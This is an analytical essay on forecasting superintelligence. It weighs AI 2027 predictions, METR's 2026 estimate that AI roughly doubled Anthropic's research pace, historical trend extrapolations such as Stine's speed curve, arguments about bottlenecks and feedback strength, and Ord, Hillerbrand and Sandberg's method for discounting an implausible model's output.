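That calculation assumes the graded measures track progress towards superintelligence, and other measures give very different results. Naam compares the original *AI 2027* scenario with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own research. He finds that the scenario's time horizons at 80% reliability are 111 times OpenAI's and 114 times Google's. But METR's estimates for Anthropic put AI's effect on research ahead of the scenario, and led Lifland and colleagues to bring their forecasts forward.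 In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace a company's whole research staff before 2029. By November, everyone in the group thought AI would probably reach that point in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down.

Even a simple hit rate depends on which predictions are counted. According to *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality*, 27 of the scenario's 53 predictions (51%) are confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track. Another 13 are only "emerging", and nine can't be tested yet. Excluding those 22 raises the hit rate to 27 out of 31, or 87%.

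### Forecasts for one year ahead

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a larger survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. The median forecasts across all respondents for the end of 2025 were as follows.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 matches an expert's solution) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
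| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters were probably more bullish about AI than almost anyone else, and they still underestimated revenue by nearly half. They erred in the other direction on public concern, expecting three times as much as there was. Their skill at predicting test scores therefore didn't carry over to predicting how society would respond.

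The survey gives little reason to trust people because they expect superintelligence soon. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Cotra came third in that survey, but she overestimated nearly every test score for 2025 and underestimated revenue. In a January 2026 post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she forecast a 24-hour time horizon, in line with the long-run trend. Within two months, that forecast looked too low.

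Cotra changed her mind because of what Claude Opus 4.6 could do. METR's test had 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Kinniment and colleagues report that such abilities are getting harder to measure, so no later measurement has given an exact answer. But if time horizons double every three to four months from 12 hours in February, they will reach about 70 to 120 hours in December, well above the range she forecast in January.

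Her forecasts about particular tasks did better. In January she named five tasks she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of 2026, and five harder ones she put at about 20%. She checked them in August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI had clearly managed two of the easier tasks, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at that year's Olympiad, and had probably managed a third, making a simple visual novel. Among the harder tasks, it had arguably produced mathematics good enough for a top journal.

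Cotra had expected about four of the first group and one of the second by December, so those probabilities look reasonable. She judged that AI was reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, with mathematics well ahead and logistics about on schedule. No AI had come close to organising a wedding for 100 guests. She notes that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI.

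The same January post gives a 10% chance to near-complete automation of AI research by the end of 2026. If that doesn't happen, it will hardly count against her forecast, because she thought there was a 90% chance it wouldn't. Most forecasts about superintelligence have this problem. When a forecaster gives an extreme event a modest probability, that probability can be off by a factor of five, and one year's outcome may not show it.

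Williams grants that the people he affectionately calls crazy seem to have the better record on capabilities. But a correct prediction of an Olympiad medal does little to resolve his doubts about speed and scale.

### Solar power, birth rates and aircraft

Official forecasters outside AI have repeatedly been too quick to predict that a trend would level off. Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives two examples. The International Energy Agency's yearly *World Energy Outlook* kept forecasting that solar installations would level off or fall slightly, but they kept rising. The United Nations kept projecting that falling birth rates would soon flatten out, but in many countries they continued to fall. South Korea's may have flattened recently, while Colombia's and Chile's are still falling.

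One forecast that is too low can be bad luck. But if a forecaster has been too low for ten years in a row, always for the same reason, she should raise her next forecast, even if she is sure the trend has to end eventually.

However, such yearly contests favor people who predict that the trend will continue. Suppose a trend has a 10% chance of ending each year. A forecast that it will last another year is right 90% of the time. But the chance that it lasts ten more years is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so a forecast that it will end within ten years is right nearly two times in three. We should therefore expect trend-followers to have a long record of correct short-range forecasts even if their ten-year forecasts usually fail.

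That is roughly what happened with aircraft. For decades, anyone who expected the airspeed record to keep rising was right, but nobody has beaten the record set in 1976. Alexander thinks a good engineer could have foreseen the technical limit, and a good economist could have foreseen the lack of money to go beyond it. Either would have had a much better reason to doubt that the record would keep rising than that a faster aeroplane seemed strange.

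### Stine's speed curve

A more ambitious graph showed the top speed of every kind of vehicle, including aircraft. Members of the US Air Force's research office drew it in 1953, according to *How to Think a Science Fiction Story* (Stine, 2011), an online copy of part of an essay by G. Harry Stine, a rocket engineer and science fiction writer. *PREDICTION* (Sullivan, 1996) dates the essay to May 1961.

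The graph starts with people walking at 4 miles an hour, then moves on to horses, ships, trains and aircraft. Each kind of transport got faster until it approached a practical limit, but a new kind always took over, so the combined curve kept getting steeper. Stine says it bent upwards even with speed on a logarithmic scale, which means speed grew faster than exponentially.

By his account, Air Force officers used the curve in 1953 to predict that something would reach orbital speed late in 1957. The Soviet satellite Sputnik did so that October. Many well-informed people were far too cautious about what would come next, even after Sputnik, as the introduction to Stine's essay shows. (I. M. Levitt directed a planetarium in Philadelphia, and *Look* was a popular magazine that pooled the opinions of scientists.)

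| Forecast | First person in space or orbit | First trip to the Moon |
|---|---|---|
| Levitt, shortly after Sputnik | By 1968 | About 2000 |
| *Look*, early 1958 | 1970 to 1980 | 1990s |
| Stine, about the same time | 1967 | No date given |
| *Look*, January 1960 | By the end of 1961 | 1967 to 1969 |
| What happened | 1961 | 1968 to circle it, 1969 to land |

*Look* predicted a date for the first person in orbit that was at least nine years too late, but two years later its prediction was right. Stine was too cautious as well, and he later criticised scientists and his fellow science-fiction writers for extending trends too timidly.

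He then extended the same curve himself and found "near-infinite speeds by 1982" for vehicles carrying people. He added that this might be too conservative. The fastest anyone had actually travelled by 1982 was nearly 40,000 km/h, reached by the crew of Apollo 10 in 1969. His other curves implied that by 1981 one person would control as much energy as the Sun produces, and that anyone born after 2000 would live forever, barring accidents.

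This curve seems to have produced a correct forecast that sounded crazy, as well as a false one that sounded even crazier. The success is less certain than the failure because the account of the 1953 prediction comes from Stine, who wrote it more than three years after Sputnik. Without the original graph, nobody can check how precisely the officers predicted the date or how much freedom they had in drawing the line.

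Broderick (1997), in *STINE*, blames the failure on the way the curve joins four or five quite different histories. That is fair, but it applies equally to the forecast for 1957, which also joined horses to trains and aircraft. Other differences between the two forecasts explain more. The officers were looking four years ahead, and engineers already had rockets they could improve. Stine was looking 21 years ahead and admitted that he had "no idea" how anyone would reach such speeds. Physicists had also known since 1905 that nothing can travel faster than light, so a reader in 1961 could have rejected infinite speed as physically impossible, whereas no law of physics ruled out a satellite.

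Stine had a predecessor in the historian Henry Adams, whom *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes as an early theorist of the singularity. Adams started from the rate at which coal extraction doubled and extended the pattern to technology and even thought. In 1909 he predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. That date has now passed, as has the one given by the population formula of 1960.

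Forecasts that sound modest can fail too. Broderick contrasts Stine with a team at British Telecommunications, whose 1996 report he considered suitably cautious. The team expected the average Western lifespan to reach 100 years by 2020, but it was around 80 that year.

### What a fair count would need

All these cases are famous or recent, so they have the same selection bias as Yudkowsky's examples of absurd ideas that came true. Suppose forecasters have extended 1,000 trends to conclusions that sounded absurd, and 50 came true. If people remember 60% of the successes and 2% of the failures, they can recall 30 successes and 19 failures. Absurd forecasts then seem to come true 61% of the time, when the real figure is 5%. Memory can also mislead in the other direction, because people remember a funny failure, such as infinite speed by 1982, but get used to a success and forget that it once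 sounded absurd.

To count fairly, a researcher would have to choose the forecasts before looking at how they turned out, perhaps by taking every forecast a particular magazine published over several decades. She would also need to know how absurd each one seemed at the time. Kokotajlo suggested to Collier that people imagine reading his 2021 story in 2021 and compare how crazy it would have seemed with how crazy *AI 2027* seems now. People will find that hard to do honestly once they know the outcome. A probability written down beforehand, such as the superforecasters' 2.3%, is a much better record of disbelief.

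Each forecast would need to be compared with a competing forecast that has its own date and probability. Someone who says only that a trend will end eventually, or that it will continue for a while, can never be proved wrong.

The count would also need roughly a hundred independent cases to tell whether absurd forecasts come true 10% or 20% of the time. Four AI tests whose scores rose for the same reason would add little more than one case. Two scenarios by the same person may not be independent either, because the same luck or skill could affect both.

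She should also score short-range forecasts separately from long-range ones, and forecasts of what AI can do separately from forecasts of its effects on society. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between its participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions, which looked three years ahead, and their estimates of the chance of catastrophe by 2100.

The tournament already meets several of these conditions, because its organisers fixed the questions and recorded everyone's probabilities in advance. The next set of questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts gave it 9%.

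## Structural reasons for AI progress to slow down or speed up

A reader in 1961 could reject Stine's infinite speeds because physicists already knew of a limit that his curve exceeded. Such doubt is structural, meaning that it rests on a stated reason why the process behind a trend should change. It is more useful than doubt about the conclusion alone, because other people can check the reason. Sceptics of superintelligence have several such reasons. Believers have a structural reason to expect faster progress, since AI now helps to build AI. In November 2026, METR published an estimate of how much it helps.

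### Why progress might slow

Thorstad, who puts the burden of proof on anyone predicting runaway growth, also gives reasons to expect slower growth. The most general is that good ideas get harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues calculated that keeping chip progress in line with Moore's law now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research effort had to grow by roughly 7% a year over four decades to maintain the same pace.

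AI also relies on growing inputs. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, says computing power is tripling every year. Five more years at that rate would require funding a 243-fold increase. But chip companies had to hire people to expand their research, whereas an AI company can run more copies of its model. If AI does the research, the research effort grows as AI improves, and progress slows only if the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than that effort.

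Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If AI makes most of a job k times faster but can't speed up a share s of it, the whole job gets faster by

1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

Suppose a fifth of the time spent on AI research goes to waiting for experiments and deciding which to run. Making everything else ten times faster would make research 3.6 times faster overall, and making everything else a thousand times faster would make it just under five times faster.

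Physical limits are the least disputed of his reasons. Chip components can't be smaller than atoms, and power stations and chip factories take years to build. But these limits mainly affect hardware, and people who expect rapid self-improvement think much of it will come from better software running on existing chips.

His last reason is that more capable hardware needn't make AI proportionally more intelligent. In chess, each doubling of a program's computing power adds roughly the same number of rating points, so a thousandfold increase in computing power doesn't produce what people would call a thousandfold increase in skill.

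It is hard to say how small such a gain is, though. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal units the way a thermometer does. In chess, for example, every 100 rating points multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by about 1.8, so progress that is linear in points is exponential in odds. Thorstad is right that nobody can infer the size of a gain in intelligence from a gain in computing power, but that doesn't show that the gain in intelligence will be small. Lewis's point also applies to any claim that AI is improving "twice as fast", since this needs a scale on which every point represents the same amount of improvement.

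### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect gradual change for a different reason. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes inventing a method from the slower stages of turning it into products and getting people and organisations to use them well. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety requirements to slow adoption further in medicine and other risky fields. They therefore think AI will transform the economy over decades, even if the methods improve quickly.

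The AI Futures Project replied later that year in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It pointed out that doctors, lawyers and programmers had adopted chatbots much faster than people adopted earlier technologies. It also doubted that the obstacles that slow ordinary inventions would hold back a superintelligence, which could find ways around them. The feedback loop doesn't depend on hospitals or factories adopting AI, because an AI company can use its own product as soon as it is ready.

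AI companies have adopted their own tools quickly. Kwa cites Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described researchers who use coding agents all day, often several at once. Slow adoption therefore gives little reason to doubt that superintelligence will arrive, though it is a good reason to doubt that superintelligence would transform the whole economy within a year or two.

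Even inside a company, AI can speed up activity more than progress. OpenAI said that its overall pace probably wouldn't match the growth in code and experiments, because research has many potential bottlenecks. Finding out how much AI speeds up progress therefore requires measuring progress directly.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best attempt so far. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use.

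The main published evidence is an index that Anthropic adapted from one by Epoch AI. It combines scores on many tests into a single number. METR compared the index's growth from March 2024 to October 2025 with its growth since then.

| Estimate | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
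| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it |

METR guessed that AI causes perhaps 80% of the present acceleration. If so, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 in the main estimate, which by itself would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as at the old rate. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed to its start in late 2025. It also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

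In April, Anthropic said that AI was "well short" of doubling its pace, but by early November it was telling investors that it might "imminently" reach that threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), finds it plausible that models from July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

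Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR also reported no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). That finding contradicts Thorstad's expectation, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too. Readers who trust METR should give its conclusions considerable weight, but others have only the index to go on, and it fits several explanations.

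In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's progress may have sped up later than OpenAI's because Anthropic benefited later from large-scale reasoning training. On Epoch AI's ordinary index, the speed of OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length, and Anthropic's doubled about a year later. If coding agents had caused a further doubling, the leading models should now be improving four times as fast as before 2024, but each company's speed seems to have doubled only once.

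This explanation fits METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers. METR says that figure could also mean that Anthropic's early scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. The late-arrival theory can be tested, because it predicts a faster but steady pace from now on, whereas feedback from AI research should make the pace keep rising.

Another reading is that Anthropic's larger Mythos models produced a single jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the scores with a jump followed by a line 1.6 to 1.7 times as steep as the old one, and found that this also fitted well. Progress still accelerates on this reading, but by less. dprkay guesses that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and has only recently reached twice the old rate. Hiring may also have helped, since two of the eleven researchers METR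 quotes mentioned it as a major factor.

OpenAI's data have led to a similar dispute. On 24 November METR published an analysis of a sudden improvement in the company's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks ordinary causes explain most of the improvement. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. gw doesn't claim to know this, but treats it as the default explanation.

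### From doubled progress to tenfold research

Cotra starts from the premise that algorithms are improving two to three times as fast as before, and infers that AI makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast. The boost to labour needed to speed up algorithmic progress that much depends on how much labour matters compared with experiments.

Suppose the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to labour to the power λ, and computing power for experiments grows as it otherwise would. Making algorithms improve S times as fast then takes S^(1/λ) times as much labour. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so λ is 0.5.

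| Importance of labour (λ) | Labour needed for algorithms to improve twice as fast | Labour needed for three times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.7 times | 15.6 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 9 times |
| 0.55 | 3.5 times | 7.4 times |
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 4.8 times |

The starting figure matters as much. If overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast and algorithms used to supply half of progress, algorithms must improve 1.8 times as fast. With λ at 0.5, that takes about 3.2 times the labour.

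Cotra then raises the estimate to about tenfold because researchers find the easy ideas first. Anthropic's human workforce still grows at roughly its old rate, so AI has to provide a larger and larger boost to keep progress at double speed. A tenfold boost would be like each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Having ten times as many researchers wouldn't achieve this, because large teams get in one another's way.

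Kwa's estimate from July is much lower. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and now produce eight times as much code but do everything else at the old speed, their output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Kwa lowered this to about 2.5 because AI helps more with unimportant code. He thought doubling overall research speed would take about 3.5 times the labour, using a λ of 0.55 suggested by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt.

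The two estimates differ partly because Kwa's is older and counts only help with coding. Kwa also treats doubled research speed as doubled progress, whereas Cotra assumes algorithms must improve by more than that because training compute is still growing at its old rate. Cotra also allows for ideas getting harder to find. Someone can therefore accept METR's doubling and still think researchers are four times as fast, not ten.

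Kwa's method also tests Thorstad's bottleneck argument. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding would only free the half of their time that researchers used to spend on coding. They could then do twice as much other work, which would need only twice as much code. Anthropic's eightfold increase in code rules out a bottleneck that strict, unless much of the extra code is worthless.

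Some of it probably is. Kwa gives the example of colleagues at METR who rebuilt a project's whole statistical method just for one sanity check. AI can also write more lines of code to do the same thing. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Correcting for a figure in the middle of that range lowers Kwa's estimate to about two.

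The twelvefold boost that Anthropic's staff informally report deserves little weight on its own. In the same METR trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may still be poor judges of their own speed.

### The AI Futures Project's surprise

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts within a week of METR's assessment. Lifland and colleagues had published a model-based forecast less than three months earlier. Even its most aggressive version, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November 2026.

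They now expect AI to be able to replace a company's research staff in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Their chances for AI that beats the best experts at virtually every task before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. They reached the 2027 date in several ways:

- Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line gives July or September 2027.
- Extending Anthropic's data on how much of its research it has automated gives late 2027.
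- Extending the productivity gains that staff report gives the middle of 2028.
- Keeping only those runs of the old model that match METR's estimate gives February 2027, or a later date if the runs must also match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 times in May.

These methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. Most of them use data from Anthropic or METR's estimate for it, so an error in either would affect several methods.

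A result that a model gave under 4% is evidence against the model, and also some evidence against the result. Suppose a forecaster fully trusted the old model, and that an assessment like METR's has a 90% chance of reporting a large speed-up if there is one and a 10% chance of reporting one by mistake. The chance that the speed-up is real rises from 4% to

0.04 × 0.9 / (0.04 × 0.9 + 0.96 × 0.1) ≈ 27%

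She can think it is probably real only if she already doubted the old model or thinks METR is less likely to be wrong. There were good reasons to doubt the old model. Its makers had admitted to huge weaknesses in its approach, and six weeks before METR reported, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to Mowshowitz. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the model's failure but reached no firm conclusion. Until they find it, their new dates should have wider margins of error than the close agreement between the methods suggests.

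### Evidence from OpenAI and Google

Naam thinks both the benchmarks and the forecasts greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. He converts the best score on Epoch AI's index at the start of September into METR's measure and gets a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. From the companies' internal work, he estimates horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, so the benchmark horizon is 133 and 177 times as long. When he compares the same models on the benchmarks and in internal work, the benchmark horizons are still 33 and 41 times as long. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts imply.

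Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports data from OpenAI's November follow-up to its earlier post. Agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They managed 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding for running models. An average over such different kinds of work can hide both rapid progress on some kinds and the kinds that will delay all the others.

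Naam lists three criticisms of his comparison, including that Epoch AI's index may be the wrong measure to convert. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that higher scores on the index depend more on mathematics than higher scores on Anthropic's version do, while METR's horizons mostly concern software. If so, converting index scores into horizons could give horizons that are too long. Correcting for this would reduce Naam's ratios, but the problem would also count against any superintelligence forecast that uses the same conversion.

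Critics also say that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam uses little data from Anthropic because the company hasn't published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. If Anthropic is that far ahead, his figures are weak evidence about its progress, which is what METR measured. The forecast could then still hold for Anthropic, but if AI research speeds itself up, the other companies should soon speed up too, since they have similar tools.

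The remaining criticism is that some of the tasks may be impossible, because real requests can be badly specified or need access that the agent doesn't have. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent must complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. If 20% are impossible, even a perfect agent can't exceed 80% at any task length. OpenAI's results are somewhat consistent with this, since success falls only from 80% to 46% while tasks become about 15 times as long. The criticism is a good reason to distrust the 12-minute figure, but it doesn't excuse the failures of an AI that has to replace a researcher, because researchers must notice when a task is impossible and change it.

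AI was also weak at this kind of judgement in METR's own November tests. Newsroom America reports that models designed evaluations METR's staff didn't find useful and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Programs can't check the choice of a research direction the way they check code or mathematics, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good. Kapoor welcomed the more open-ended tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

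If judgement stays this weak, it is a strong candidate for Thorstad's bottleneck. By the formula for bottlenecks, a tenfold gain is possible only if AI speeds up more than 90% of a researcher's work. But the tests covered public models, and people still choose the research directions at every leading company. AI could have doubled the pace of progress without good judgement of its own, but might need it to speed up progress much more.

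Google DeepMind's evidence at first supported the sceptics. In October the lab reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to the news site Decrypt. Its internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The lab credited the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview that The News International reported on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

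Both statements may be true. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, September 2026) suggests that better AI may be needed just to keep progress at the same rate, because each advance is harder than the last. Google's AI could then be contributing a great deal while its index rises no faster than before. An executive's remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a measured index, though it may reflect newer models.

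### How strong the feedback has to be

Naam accepts that AI is helping to improve itself, and he expects it to progress faster than nearly any other technology. In the September essay, he mainly argues that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away.

In a simple model of this feedback, each unit of progress in AI makes researchers productive enough to produce a further g units. One unit therefore leads to 1 + g + g² + … units in total, which is 1/(1 − g) if g is below one. If g is 0.5, feedback doubles the pace of progress and then stops adding to it. If g is one or more, each round of progress is at least as large as the last, and progress continues even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stop growing.

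| Strength of feedback (g) | Eventual pace of progress |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 times |
| 0.2 | 1.25 times |
| 0.41 | 1.7 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |
| 1 or more | No limit |

If feedback has to be five to ten times stronger to reach one, g is now between 0.1 and 0.2, which would eventually make progress at most 1.25 times as fast. METR's estimate implies progress 1.7 times as fast, or a g of about 0.41. If METR is right, Naam's figure from September was at most about half the correct value for Anthropic, but the feedback would still need to become about two and a half times stronger to reach one and run away.

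This model probably understates g, because the effects of the newest AI haven't all appeared yet. It also treats g as fixed, while the dispute is largely about how g will change. Believers expect it to rise as AI takes over more kinds of work, since people slow the loop down wherever they are still needed. Thorstad's reasons suggest that it will fall as ideas get harder to find and a shortage of chips delays experiments. Cotra's route to superintelligence within a year requires g to rise quickly, and a doubling alone doesn't show whether it will.

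The cost of researchers' AI use could also weaken the loop. dprkay notes that the top tenth of OpenAI's researchers by AI use were using at least $7,500 worth a day by mid-August, after their usage doubled in about five weeks. Even if that usage costs OpenAI only a tenth as much, the company can afford only a few more doublings. The price of a given level of AI ability is falling fast, but researchers tend to want the newest and most expensive models.

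### What to look for in 2027

Sceptics and believers expect different results over the next year, and outsiders should be able to see many of them.

| Observation by late 2027 | If feedback is compounding | If the speed-up was a single gain or has hit a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's index | Rises faster and faster | Keeps to its present line or flattens |
| Google's and OpenAI's indexes | Rise faster as their tools improve | Speed up once at most |
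| OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% reliability | About two hours or more | Well under an hour |
| AI-designed evaluations | METR's staff find some useful | Still few or none |
| Code changes at Google that need people | Far fewer, and faster progress | Far fewer, but the same progress |

The shape of Anthropic's index is the most informative of these. dprkay reads it as now rising by about 29 points a year. Another 29 points would be remarkable progress, but it would fit nostalgebraist's explanation at least as well as Cotra's. If the index rises by 20 points in the first half of 2027 and 30 in the second, that would be hard to explain as a one-off benefit from reasoning training. A scale can stretch at the top, so Lewis's objection applies here too, and a faster rise should also appear in work that doesn't depend on the index.

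OpenAI's internal horizon provides such a check. In a year, it would grow from 12 minutes to two hours at a tenfold annual rate, or to about 40 minutes at the older rate of one doubling every seven months. However, OpenAI would have to keep reporting on comparable tasks, and researchers tend to hand over harder work as agents improve, which can hold the figure down while AI gets better.

Google's code is useful because we can look at automation separately from its effects. If people steer only a third of code changes by next autumn but the index keeps the same slope, the bottleneck is somewhere other than coding. That would be good evidence for Thorstad's view and against an imminent explosion.

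The companies' own deadlines are less informative. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and the AI Futures Project expects one that could replace a whole staff in 2027. A company can claim to have met its goal by defining it generously. Missing the date by six months would also be weak evidence about whether feedback is compounding, since the project's own methods give dates more than a year apart.

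A slowdown would support the sceptics only if it had the causes they name. If governments or companies agree to pace development, as Amodei and others have urged, progress could slow even though the feedback was strong enough for runaway growth. A slowdown would support Thorstad if chips were scarce, but not if companies had decided to leave them idle. To tell these causes apart, outsiders need to know how much computing power the companies used for research as well as how much their models improved. Anthropic dropped a planned METR check on how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, so a repeat of the assessment would be more useful if it included that check.

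## How a forecaster should weigh an implausible conclusion

Next year's results may show how strong the feedback in AI research is, but a forecaster who needs a number today can't wait for them. Suppose her model gives a 60% chance of superintelligence by some date. She has checked the model and found no mistake, but she still doesn't believe the result. How far she should move from 60% depends on how likely the model is to be wrong and what probability she would give if it were.

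### Allowing for a broken model

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how to do this for a very different worry, that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth. Physicists had calculated that the chance was tiny. Ord and his co-authors pointed out that such a figure is only the chance of disaster if the physicists' argument is sound. If X is the outcome and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

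P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The forecaster multiplies the model's output by her trust in the model, then adds a fallback estimate multiplied by her distrust. The fallback is the probability she would give if she learned that the model was worthless. With 50% trust, an output of 60% and a fallback of 5%, she gets

0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 5% = 32.5%

The table shows how the answer changes with her trust and her fallback when the model's output is 60%.

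| Trust in the model | Fallback of 1% | Fallback of 5% | Fallback of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13% | 16% | 28% |
| 50% | 31% | 33% | 40% |
| 80% | 48% | 49% | 52% |

Ordinary doubt about a model therefore doesn't bring a forecaster's probability for its conclusion close to zero. If she would give the conclusion 5% were the model unsound, her overall probability can fall below 10% only if she gives the model less than a one in eleven chance of being sound.

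The formula weakens confident sceptical conclusions just as much. In an example from Ord and his co-authors, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe if it is, the overall chance is about one in a million. Similarly, suppose a sceptic has an argument that puts the chance of superintelligence by 2030 at one in a million. If she allows a 5% chance that the argument is flawed, and would put the chance of superintelligence at 10% if it were, her overall estimate should be about 1 in 200.

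Nuño Sempere, of the forecasting group Samotsvety, suggested a similar calculation to his colleagues for AI risk, and had a weak impression that some of the most enthusiastic believers skip it. He also argues for keeping trust in an argument fairly low even when it seems to have no flaws, because few people have seriously looked for them. A small community has spent years producing arguments that AI is dangerous, while people who find the idea silly usually work on something else, so nobody has put the same effort into the case against.

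The forecaster can estimate her trust in an argument more carefully by judging its parts separately. Ord and colleagues distinguish the theory behind an argument, the particular model built on it, and the calculations. For an extrapolation of time horizons, the theory is that the length of the tasks an AI can do measures its ability to do research. The model includes the shape of the curve and the horizon chosen as the threshold. The calculations include the code, and the *AI 2027* forecasters' code had a bug. If she gives the theory an 80% chance of being adequate, the model a 70% chance of being adequate if the theory is, and the code a 90% chance of being correct, her trust in the argument is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 50%.

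A second argument raises a forecaster's trust in an implausible conclusion only if it can be sound when the first is flawed. If two independent arguments each have a 50% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is only 25%. For two extrapolations of the same METR data, that chance might be nearly 50%.

### Which way a broken model errs

The fallback is usually the hardest part to estimate. It needn't be near zero, because the failure of a forecast doesn't mean that nothing will happen. In 1954, American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield 4 to 8 megatons. Their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons. Someone who rightly doubted the model would still have been badly wrong to expect a smaller explosion.

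Lifland has had the same difficulty correcting his own models. The *AI 2027* model gave December 2028 as the median date for a superhuman coder, but he distrusted it and said 2030. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* replaced it in December 2025. Lifland again chose a later date than his model did, moving his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data.

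Eleven months later, Lifland and colleagues expected AI that could replace a company's whole research staff to arrive in 2027. If they are right, both corrections moved the forecast in the wrong direction. The first was still reasonable, because a bug in the old model made its dates too early. He had good grounds for distrusting his models, but AI may be advancing faster than either model predicted.

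Sempere thinks unknown problems mostly delay AI, because wars and pandemics disrupt supply chains. That is a sensible reason for a forecaster to move her estimate later. If she knew only that the model may be wrong, she couldn't tell whether to move it earlier or later.

### A trap in discounting by distance

A forecaster can contradict herself if she applies the formula separately at each date and trusts a model less for later dates. Lowering her trust this way seems natural because forecast errors grow as she looks further ahead.

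| Years ahead | Trust | Model's output | Fallback | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 20% | 2% | 18% |
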